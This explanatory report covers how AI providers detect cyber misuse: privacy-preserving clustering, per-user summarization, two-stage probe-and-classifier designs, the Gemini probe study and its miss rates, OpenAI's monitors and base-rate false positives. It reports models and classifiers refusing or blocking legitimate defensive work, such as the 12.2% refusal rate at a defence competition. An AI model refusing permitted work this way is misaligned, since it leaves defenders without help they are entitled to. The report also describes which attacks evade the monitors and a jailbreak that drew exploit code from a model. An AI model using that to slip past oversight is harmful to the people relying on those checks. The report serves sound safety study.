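In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a version of Clio's process with this guarantee at Google. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method of the same type, describes how Urania works. A model extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation, and a private algorithm groups the conversations into clusters. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts in each cluster, selects the most common keywords and produces a description from them. The noise and the selection of common keywords protect a person even if a model fails to remove their name from one conversation.

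Liu and colleagues found that Urania still extracted meaningful insights and was more robust in a privacy test than a non-private process modelled on Clio. Evaluators also preferred Urania's descriptions to non-private ones in a Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026).

However, the guarantee turns the minimum-size problem into a mathematical limit on detecting attacks. Suppose a record covers everything one user does, ε is 1, and δ is negligible. If a report had a one-in-a-million chance of describing a certain attack without the intruder's data, including that data could raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million. The limit is looser if each conversation counts as a separate record, because an intruder contributes many. But a tool that reliably exposed one user's unusual activity could not also give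 that user strong differential privacy. Urania is therefore well suited to publishing broad patterns of use, but not to finding a lone intruder.

### Summarizing one user at a time

Anthropic's other method, hierarchical summarization, begins with individual users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company developed it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, a feature launched in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing a page or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and a classifier that scores each request separately would have trouble telling the two apart.

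A model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effects outside the conversation. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, fit into a single prompt, and a model uses them to write a report on the overall activity. In the report, the model rates the level of harm and cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the activity looks harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding whether to act.

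The instructions cover a list of known harms and anything else that is clearly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not specifically listed. Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to determine harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users highly reliable but publish no error rates for them. Those rates would matter more for detecting intrusions, because the user's purpose has to be inferred from many separate steps.

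This method has no minimum number of accounts, so it could catch the intruder whom Clio misses, but it protects privacy less. The summaries describe identifiable users, so Anthropic applies the same access controls to them as to the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. The method also usually analyses each user separately, so an intruder with three accounts would appear in three reports, each covering only part of the operation. Clio may be better at linking the accounts if they make many similar requests, as the spam network did.

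## How cyber misuse classifiers draw the line

Clio and hierarchical summarization work on stored conversations, so they can take hours. A cyber misuse classifier that blocks requests has to run while the user waits, often with little information besides the text.

A misuse classifier that reads only the text of a request can identify what kind of help the user wants, but not whether the target's owner has authorized the work. Whether the help does harm depends largely on that authorization. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network, may ask for the same script as a criminal. If their requests are identical, the classifier must treat them alike, and it will be wrong about one of them. Suppose one in 50 people who send a certain request is an attacker. Blocking the request stops that attacker along with 49 people doing legitimate work, so it makes sense only if the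 harm prevented outweighs the work lost.

Attackers can falsely claim to have permission, so providers look for evidence outside the conversation, for example by verifying organizations before giving them wider access.

### Four categories and one ambiguous request

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to tell apart.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
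|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware; moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
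| Benign use | Analysing security logs; fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow |

Prohibited tasks are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, but Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of them, such as moving data out of a network or evading antivirus software. The category also depends on what the user wants to do with the material. Debugging malware is prohibited, for example, while reverse engineering it to learn how it works is benign. These classifiers do not cover thefts from cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware, so a chart of cyber flags leaves them out.

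Suppose a user pastes in the source code of a file parser and asks the model to find a memory error. The user may have written the parser, may be auditing it as a volunteer, or may want to attack a company that runs it. Anthropic's categories classify the request mainly by how hard the flaw is to find, not by who owns the code, which the classifier usually cannot verify. The request is low-risk dual use if other widely available models could find the flaw. Otherwise, Anthropic calls it "high-uplift" vulnerability finding and treats it as high-risk. Once someone has found the flaw, asking for a patch is benign, but asking for a working exploit is high-risk even if the user wrote all the code.

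This rule is hard to apply because, when the request arrives, nobody may know what flaws the code contains, let alone how hard they are to find. A classifier that runs on the reply has the flaw in its input, but it still has to estimate whether another model would have found it.

The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered the flaw then would have given attackers something no other tool offered, but one that finds it today gives them nothing, because every scanner detects it. Similarly, a request could move from high-risk to low-risk within months even if the user, the prompt and the model stayed the same.

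### What a wider safety margin trades away

A provider can widen the safety margin by lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a session. Suppose scores for harmless sessions follow a bell curve centred on 0 and scores for harmful sessions follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of harmless sessions and 75% of harmful ones. Lowering it to 1.64 blocks 5% of harmless sessions and 91% of harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, the lower threshold blocks 16 more harmful sessions and about 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 250 harmless sessions for each additional harmful one.

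Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available, though it knew the false positives would frustrate users. Much of the low-risk dual-use category falls inside this margin.

The margin also serves as a buffer against jailbreaks, because one that gets a request slightly past the classifier may unlock only tasks that Anthropic considers unlikely to be dangerous. According to Anthropic, this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their report preceded the model's suspension in June 2026. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. That supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak added little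 to what attackers could already do, but the jailbreak also shows that the classifier let through requests it was supposed to block.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A provider can also narrow what a classifier flags. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates after launch that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer benign requests.

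### Screening cheaply, then checking carefully

A large language model can read a request in context and apply a detailed policy, but running one on every request is expensive. Many systems therefore use two stages. A cheap classifier, often a probe, screens all the traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what the probe passes on. If the probe costs c per request, the stronger classifier costs C, and the probe passes on a fraction f of requests, then

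**average cost per request = c + f × C**

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that a probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. It needs so little because it reads activations that the monitored model has already computed. If the classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request (C = 1), the probe uses 0.0001 (c = 0.0001), and the probe passes on 1% of requests, the two-stage system uses an average of 0.0101 units per request, about 99% less than running the classifier on every request. If the classifier used as much compute as the model it monitors, running it on every request would roughly double the provider's total compute, while the two-stage system would add about 1%.

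Checking only the flagged requests saves less compute if they are longer than average, which could happen if they include long agent sessions. If each takes five times as much compute to check as an average request, the second stage uses about 5% of the compute needed to check everything, instead of 1%.

The second stage, a stronger classifier, removes many false positives but cannot catch attacks that the probe missed. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, it flags 95 harmful and 999 harmless sessions for the second stage. If the stronger classifier blocks 90% of the flagged harmful sessions and 5% of the flagged harmless ones, the system blocks about 86 harmful and 50 harmless sessions. Precision rises from 9% for the probe alone to 63%, while recall falls from 95% to about 86%.

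Providers also differ in what the first stage does. OpenAI's, as described earlier, only recognises sensitive subjects. Recognising security work is easier than recognising an attack, so this stage should miss fewer attacks, but it also sends harmless security work to the next stage. Kramár and colleagues instead use a probe with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model, which saves compute on both obvious attacks and obviously harmless prompts.

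### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that would recognise when users asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations in which harmful intent emerged over several turns. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts.

They then tested the probes on nine kinds of material, much of it unlike the training data. The harmless tests included ordinary coding prompts, security questions that resemble attacks, and coding prompts padded with related software to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The attacks included short requests, requests buried in similarly long prompts, conversations that escalate over several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests that another Gemini model had rewritten to avoid detection.

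A probe reads a list of activations for every token, and its design determines how it combines them into one score. The simplest design, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum at each token and averages the results:

**score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w · xⱼ**

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is a list of weights learned in training. Averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and harmless tokens each score −1. In a prompt of 60 tokens, the average is about 8. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a fully harmless prompt would score.

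An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the harmless tokens can still outweigh the rest if there are enough of them. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. It has several "heads", each looking for a different pattern, and adds up the highest value that each head finds:

**score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)**

In this formula, yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j, and vₕ is the pattern learned by head h. A long prompt no longer weakens the signal from a short attack, but each extra harmless token adds another chance of an accidentally high value. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts.

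The design the researchers chose for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares it with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Test material | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Harmless material flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
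| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
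| Rewritten attacks | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well without being trained on any. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, missing 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. In conversations over several turns, the selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 41 training examples may have been too few. Both classifiers also missed many rewritten attacks, so neither would reliably stop an attacker who adapts.

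The selected probe's 0.7% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false flags per million. The rate is much higher for harmless security questions, so people who work in security are the most likely to be falsely flagged. The difference is partly due to how the researchers chose the threshold. They minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false flags on unrelated harmless traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions. They considered it acceptable to flag security questions occasionally but wanted almost never to flag other harmless traffic.

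The researchers also ran the tests on real prompts with a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks. This smaller safety margin reduced false alarms but increased missed attacks. The selected design flagged 2.0% of short security questions, down from 6.7%, and missed 16.7% of short attacks, up from 8.6%. For attacks over several turns, the share missed rose from 26% to 39%.

On the weighted measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.18% for the linear probe. These numbers depend on the chosen weights and do not estimate how often each classifier would be wrong on live traffic. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than using either alone. In the main results, the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. One combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5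 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The selected design's advantage over linear probes is well supported. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and resampled the results, and it beat the linear probes every time. Its advantage over the other leading designs is unclear, and so is the ranking of most of the combined systems, because their error bars overlap. Some test sets were also small. The error rates on harmless multi-turn security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that this test contained only 61 conversations. A single mistake would then change the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

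The study also covered only what users send to the model. It did not test whether a probe can detect a harmful reply while the model is writing it, or detect that an agent's task has become an attack partway through. That matters for the parser example, where the request may look ordinary and only the reply shows what kind of flaw the model has found. Google has nevertheless put cyber misuse probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

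### OpenAI's monitors from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

OpenAI's monitoring became more elaborate during 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model OpenAI released in February, for suspicious behaviour and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic. In March, the company extended its protections for "High" cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

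With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced the activation classifiers described earlier and also used automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This figure doesn't show what share of harmful requests the safeguards catch (their recall), because that also requires an estimate of how many got through. A wider safety margin could account for the tenfold increase by blocking more ambiguous requests, even if the system caught few additional attacks.

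Astra's first stage uses both an updated version of the older topic classifiers and classifiers that read activations. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoning model in the second stage. This reduces the chance that the first stage misses an attack, but it also sends more conversations to the second stage. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each one. Each new model therefore brings a risk of instrument drift.

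OpenAI tests the whole system on difficult examples that experts have checked. Some are borderline cases from real traffic, some are conversations that investigators want the system to catch, and some are synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI has not seen in use. OpenAI finds that Astra's reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's. Performance may differ in live traffic, because the test contains only kinds of misuse that OpenAI already knew about or imagined.

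OpenAI also draws the line differently from Anthropic. For users without trusted access, it restricts "scaled agentic vulnerability research and chained exploit development", among other things. Both restrictions concern the size of an operation more than the content of one message. Anthropic blocks exploit development in general, along with any search for flaws that other models would struggle to find. The same user could therefore trigger a block from one company and not the other, and their published counts of blocked requests would not be comparable.

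The line can differ between two users of the same model. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it normally allows, and the monitors examine more of the surrounding context. This is a sensible use of information that a single request lacks, but it makes refusals poor evidence about the account, because a user under the stricter rules will be refused more often without changing behaviour. If the provider counted those refusals as new signs of misuse, one mistaken assessment could reinforce itself.

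### What a block leaves in the record

When a classifier blocks a request, the provider still learns what the user asked for. The request is evidence of intent, but weak evidence if defenders often ask for the same thing. A blocked request does not show what the model would have answered, whether the answer would have worked, or what the user would have done with it.

Suppose 100 attackers ask for help with an intrusion. The classifier stops 90 of them, and investigators later establish that four of the other ten succeeded. Without the classifier, the number of successes could have been anywhere from four, if the 90 would all have failed anyway, to 94, if they would all have succeeded. Applying the 40% success rate of the ten to all 100 would be a mistake, because those ten may have got through by being unusually skilled or by asking for something milder.

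A stricter classifier can also increase the number of suspicious requests even if the number of attackers stays the same, because an attacker who would have asked once may rephrase a blocked request ten times. Counting users instead of requests reduces this problem, unless attackers respond by opening new accounts.

Fallback gives the provider more information than a plain refusal, because when Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, the provider can see what the user does with the weaker model's help. The user might have achieved more with Fable 5, but the provider cannot tell how much more from the record. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions in early usage data involved no fallback. The remaining sessions are likely to be concentrated in security and biology, where the classifiers operate, so fallback could affect a much larger share of cyber sessions than of all sessions.

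A provider can replay blocked requests in a closed environment with the classifiers turned off to find out whether the model would have produced a working exploit. The provider still wouldn't know whether the user would have found a vulnerable target, adapted the exploit to it and gone unnoticed.

Classifiers affect comparisons between tests and deployment. Developers often test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, but ordinary customers use it with its classifiers on. If recorded intrusions fell from 20 a month to five after a provider widened its classifiers' safety margin, the model could be just as capable as before, and the attackers could have moved to another one. Verified customers with fewer restrictions show the provider more of what the model can do on offensive tasks, because more of their work runs to completion. But they are mostly security professionals working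 with permission, and their results may differ greatly from what an attacker would achieve against an actively defended target.

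## False positives and their cost to defenders

Because attacks are so rare, most flags from even an accurate detector are false positives. In the earlier example, 100 of one million conversations were harmful, and only 90 of about 1,090 flags were correct, a precision of about 8%.

To reach 50% precision, the detector could raise only as many false flags as correct ones, or 90 among 999,900 harmless conversations. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 100 attacks at the original false-positive rate would raise precision only to 9%.

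| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

### An argument from intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that software searching computer logs for break-ins can raise mostly false alarms even with a low false-positive rate, because attacks are rare. Its example is a small site. Each day, the site produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions that leave traces in ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. If a detector caught every attack and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

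Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He also worried that false alarms would make security staff distrust the detector. Nobody had run experiments on such staff, but research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in a system when half its alarms are false.

This arithmetic applies equally to language-model traffic. Axelsson also expected harmless activity to grow faster than attacks, and the same could happen to an AI provider. If harmless traffic doubled while attacks stayed at 100, precision would fall from 8% to about 4%.

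Axelsson's security officer had to investigate each false alarm, however, whereas a misuse classifier can block a request without human involvement, so a false alarm harms the user instead. A provider can also have a language model check flags before a person sees them. And it can combine conversations from one account, while Axelsson treated every ten log records as a separate event and acknowledged that this avoided the question of how much data a detector needs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. These could suit account reviews, but not a classifier that must act in time to stop a reply.

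False flags are also unevenly spread. Suppose 1% of the harmless conversations, about 10,000, are security work, and they attract 900 of the 1,000 false flags. The detector then wrongly flags 9% of harmless security conversations and only 0.01% of the rest. A security engineer with ten such conversations a day would average almost one false flag a day, even though the overall rate is still 0.1%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true positives. Such analysis could show a provider whose work its detector keeps interrupting.

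### Blocks, refusals and the safety margin

A security engineer who gets no useful answer may have run into a classifier's mistake, a refusal by the model, or a deliberate block by the provider. The provider can reduce a classifier's mistakes by retraining it. Refusals come from the model's training and may be recorded only in the text of the reply. A deliberate block inside the safety margin is a policy choice, and a more accurate classifier would apply it more consistently.

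People use "false positive" for both mistaken and deliberate blocks. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's wide margin in June, it called the extra blocks on benign requests false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 applies the term to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Under the second definition, a provider could eliminate its false positives by declaring that it meant to block those uses. Anthropic's published categories limit this somewhat, because the company says that blocks on work it classes as benign, such as incident response, are likely to be false positives.

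The model's own refusals seem to explain little of the trouble defenders have with Fable. With the production classifiers off, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, and Fable 5.1 refused none. Those prompts covered 16 policy areas, so the result is not specific to security work. Refusals matter more for some other models. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

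### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, measured refusals by three models from 2024 on real defensive work. It used 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so the study counted every refusal as a mistake. It identified refusals by searching replies for phrases typical of refusals.

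The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), at 43.8%, compared with 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", which was 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they did not compare matched pairs, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The published rates also imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of these words and that about seven in eight refusals involved prompts without them. Avoiding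 these words would therefore not have spared defenders most refusals. Embeddings of the prompts predicted refusals much better than keywords did, which suggests that the models were reacting to a broader resemblance to harmful requests.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat claims of authorization as signs of a jailbreak, since attackers make them too. The models refused 50% of prompts that contained both an authorization claim and an attack-related word, but judging from the published rates, there were only about ten such prompts.

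In a check of 200 replies, the phrase search counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but the overall rate may not be one. The search and the reviewers agreed on 80% of replies, so the search wrongly counted 35 replies as refusals and missed five. It found far fewer refusals in the full dataset, which left many more replies in which it could miss one. If the same error rates apply there, the false refusals and the missed ones roughly cancel out and the total stays at about 12%, though this estimate depends heavily on those five misses.

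It is also unclear how serious each refusal was. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) says the 12.2% covers outright refusals and that the rate rises if vague, unusable answers are included. But according to the paper, its total already includes them.

These results don't measure how often a misuse classifier blocks defenders, and all three models are about two years old. They do show why the problem is hard for a classifier too, since the requests defenders most need answered can closely resemble an attacker's. Kramár and colleagues similarly found that their probes flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary prompts.

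### How often the classifiers fire

Benchmarks also reveal false positives, because the people running them are testing a model, not attacking anyone. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, triggered a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* cites evaluators' reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Both rates are far above the rate in early data from live use, where 5% or less of sessions involved fallback. Long technical tasks give a classifier more chances to fire than a typical chat does.

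Anthropic narrowed what it blocks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 5* reports that classifier triggers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42%, apparently for Fable 5, to 5% for Opus 5. This 88% drop is close to Anthropic's estimate.

Part of this drop comes from a policy change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that, at every access level, the model may search source code for vulnerabilities, a task Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. Searching compiled programs remains blocked, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Anthropic also reports fewer blocks on benign work such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents, with nearly the same coverage of harmful requests as Fable 5.

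Fable 5.1, released in September, also permits searches of source code. To measure false positives on other defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. This is good evidence that the classifiers changed, because all of them were tested on the same kind of traffic. It is weaker evidence of how often they interrupt defenders in practice, because the language model's judgements served as ground truth and the sample left out people who had given up on Claude for security work. Anthropic's separate test of vulnerability finding used traffic from its monitoring probes, so harmless work that the probes never pick up may be underrepresented.

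### What the safeguards cost in performance

The safeguards' effect on benchmark scores depends on how much of the work resembles hacking. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial digest of the Fable 5 system card, Fable 5 scored 80 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and the same model without the extra safeguards scored 80.3. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and the unrestricted model scored 88. If falling back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials caused the whole 3.7-point gap, success in those trials fell by about 18 percentage points. That is much more than the 5.3-point gap between the unrestricted model and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7 on the whole benchmark, so the classifiers may have fired mostly on tasks where the stronger model had a larger advantage. Switching models partway through a task may also have lowered the score.

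The gap is much larger on offensive work. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic tested it with safeguards off, and the table compares it with Opus 4.8, also tested with safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
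| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, share of 250 attempts | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Complete exploits for V8 flaws, in 410 attempts | 222 | 2 |
| Memory error or more serious flaw found in open-source software | 78.7% | 38.5% |

These gaps mostly reflect help with exploit development that Anthropic intends its classifiers to block. Penetration testers without verified access also lose this help when they use Fable 5.1.

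### Reports from defenders

Security professionals complained about Fable 5 soon after its release. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, said it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even requests to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Anthropic classes news and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign, so refusing to read an ordinary security blog would probably be a false positive. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said routine terms, including "CVEs" (catalogued software flaws) and "impact analysis", frequently triggered fallback to Opus 4.8.

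The same practitioner said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that they had seen many more false positives in testing. The 5% seems to be the share of all sessions that fell back, for any reason. Because attacks are rare, almost all those sessions were probably harmless, so the 5% may be close to the false-positive rate across all users. It is a poor guide to the rate for security teams, so both the reported figure and the practitioner's experience could be accurate.

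The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak report was also about what counts as defensive work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon's concerns were mainly about Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who saw a copy of the findings, said they involved prompts designed to support defensive work.

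Incident responders have less time than other defenders to work around a block. Mowshowitz reports second-hand that responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used commercial Claude models without verified access. A team without such access is subject to the ordinary blocks unless it arranged an exemption beforehand. Campbell reports that the models in the Scale study were somewhat more likely to help when a defender described damage already under way, but not when the prompt also contained attack-related words or a claim of authorization.

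### The dispute over wide margins

One argument for a wide margin is that a missed attack can be much worse than an interruption. In the earlier example of a lower threshold, the classifier blocked about 250 more harmless sessions for each additional harmful one. If each interruption takes ten minutes, defenders lose about 42 hours of work. That is a small loss if it prevents a serious intrusion, but a large one if the attacker can get the same help from another model. A wide margin also provides the buffer against jailbreaks described earlier.

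Supporters also dispute the comparison with an unrestricted model. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the alternative to Fable falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. On this view, defenders lose nothing they had before, because the margin let Anthropic release the stronger model widely. The argument is strong when a blocked request still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, but weaker for a team that pays Fable's higher price, mostly does security work and gets Opus-level help for much of it.

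Critics reply that attackers can choose models without such restrictions, while many defenders must use employer-approved tools. Campbell and colleagues expect this disadvantage to grow with automation. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent responding to an intrusion may fail unnoticed and report the job as complete. Defenders who can choose may move to open-weight models, where no provider sees their work. The Scale study does not show how often defenders switch, because it measured refusals and did not track what the students did next.

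If defenders left, the telemetry would also be distorted. If half of the 1,000 false flags in the example disappeared because security teams had left, precision would rise from 8% to 15%, even though neither the detector nor the number of attacks had changed. Defenders who stay may rephrase blocked requests until one works, which can look like an attempted jailbreak.

A wider margin also makes a real increase in attacks harder to detect. Suppose it raises recall from 90% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The million conversations then produce about 5,100 flags, of which 97 are correct. If attacks doubled, the count would rise by 97, which is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation expected from chance. With the narrower margin, it would rise by 90, or about 2.7 standard deviations. But a provider that stores scores can avoid most of this problem by blocking at a low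 threshold and counting only flags above a higher one.

Opus 5 is the best evidence that Anthropic could have interrupted fewer defenders without losing much protection. Its classifiers covered nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's, and it was about as robust against Anthropic's automated attacker. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs completed one offensive task with Opus 5 in roughly 100 hours. But they produced no working exploit using Fable 5.1 alone, which has a wider margin, in about 74 hours.

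These results do not prove the narrower margin would be safe on every model. The tests cover only known or imagined kinds of misuse, and a jailbreak of Opus 5 would help an attacker less than a jailbreak of a more capable model. Without safeguards, Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52% of attempts, compared with 98% for the model behind Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is keeping the wider margin because of that model's greater cyber capability.

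## Validating a classifier when confirmed attacks are rare

Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure than recall on a test set, because the provider would have to know which sessions were attacks, including those no detector flagged.

### What makes a session an attack

A session is part of an attack if the user is trying or preparing to get into a system without the owner's permission. Proof of permission is usually outside the conversation, so providers rely on labels that differ in strength. The table ranks these labels from weakest to strongest.

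| Label | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judgement by a model | The text resembles prohibited activity | The answer depends on how the provider words the question |
| Human review | Someone who read the session thinks it was harmful | The reviewer can rarely check permission |
| Ban | The provider was confident enough to act | It may rest entirely on the first two labels |
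| Outside corroboration | Someone with other evidence noticed the same activity | That person may not know about permission either |
| Confirmed victim | The owner says someone broke in without permission | Failed attacks leave no victim |

The weakest label can be very unstable. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, asked a Llama model to spot malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. Across four wordings of the question, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the malicious instructions and wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 18.9% of harmless prompts. A ban is a firmer decision but may add no new evidence. For example, Anthropic judged Guru and colleagues' 832 banned accounts to be harmful, which is weaker evidence than 832 confirmed intrusions.

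These labels can conflict when the session is a penetration test. Suppose a bank hires a tester and tells only its head of security. The tester has a coding agent scan the bank's servers, break into one and copy ten customer records as proof. A model applying the provider's policy labels the session an attack. A human reviewer finds the signed contract in an earlier session and labels the later one harmless. The bank's monitoring staff, unaware of the test, report the tester's internet address to an industry group, and the provider matches it to the account. This appears to corroborate an attack until the head of security explains that the bank authorized the test. Whether the provider bans the account may depend on whom it hears from first. If the tester had also accessed a supplier's server, which the contract did not cover, the same session would contain both authorized work and an intrusion.

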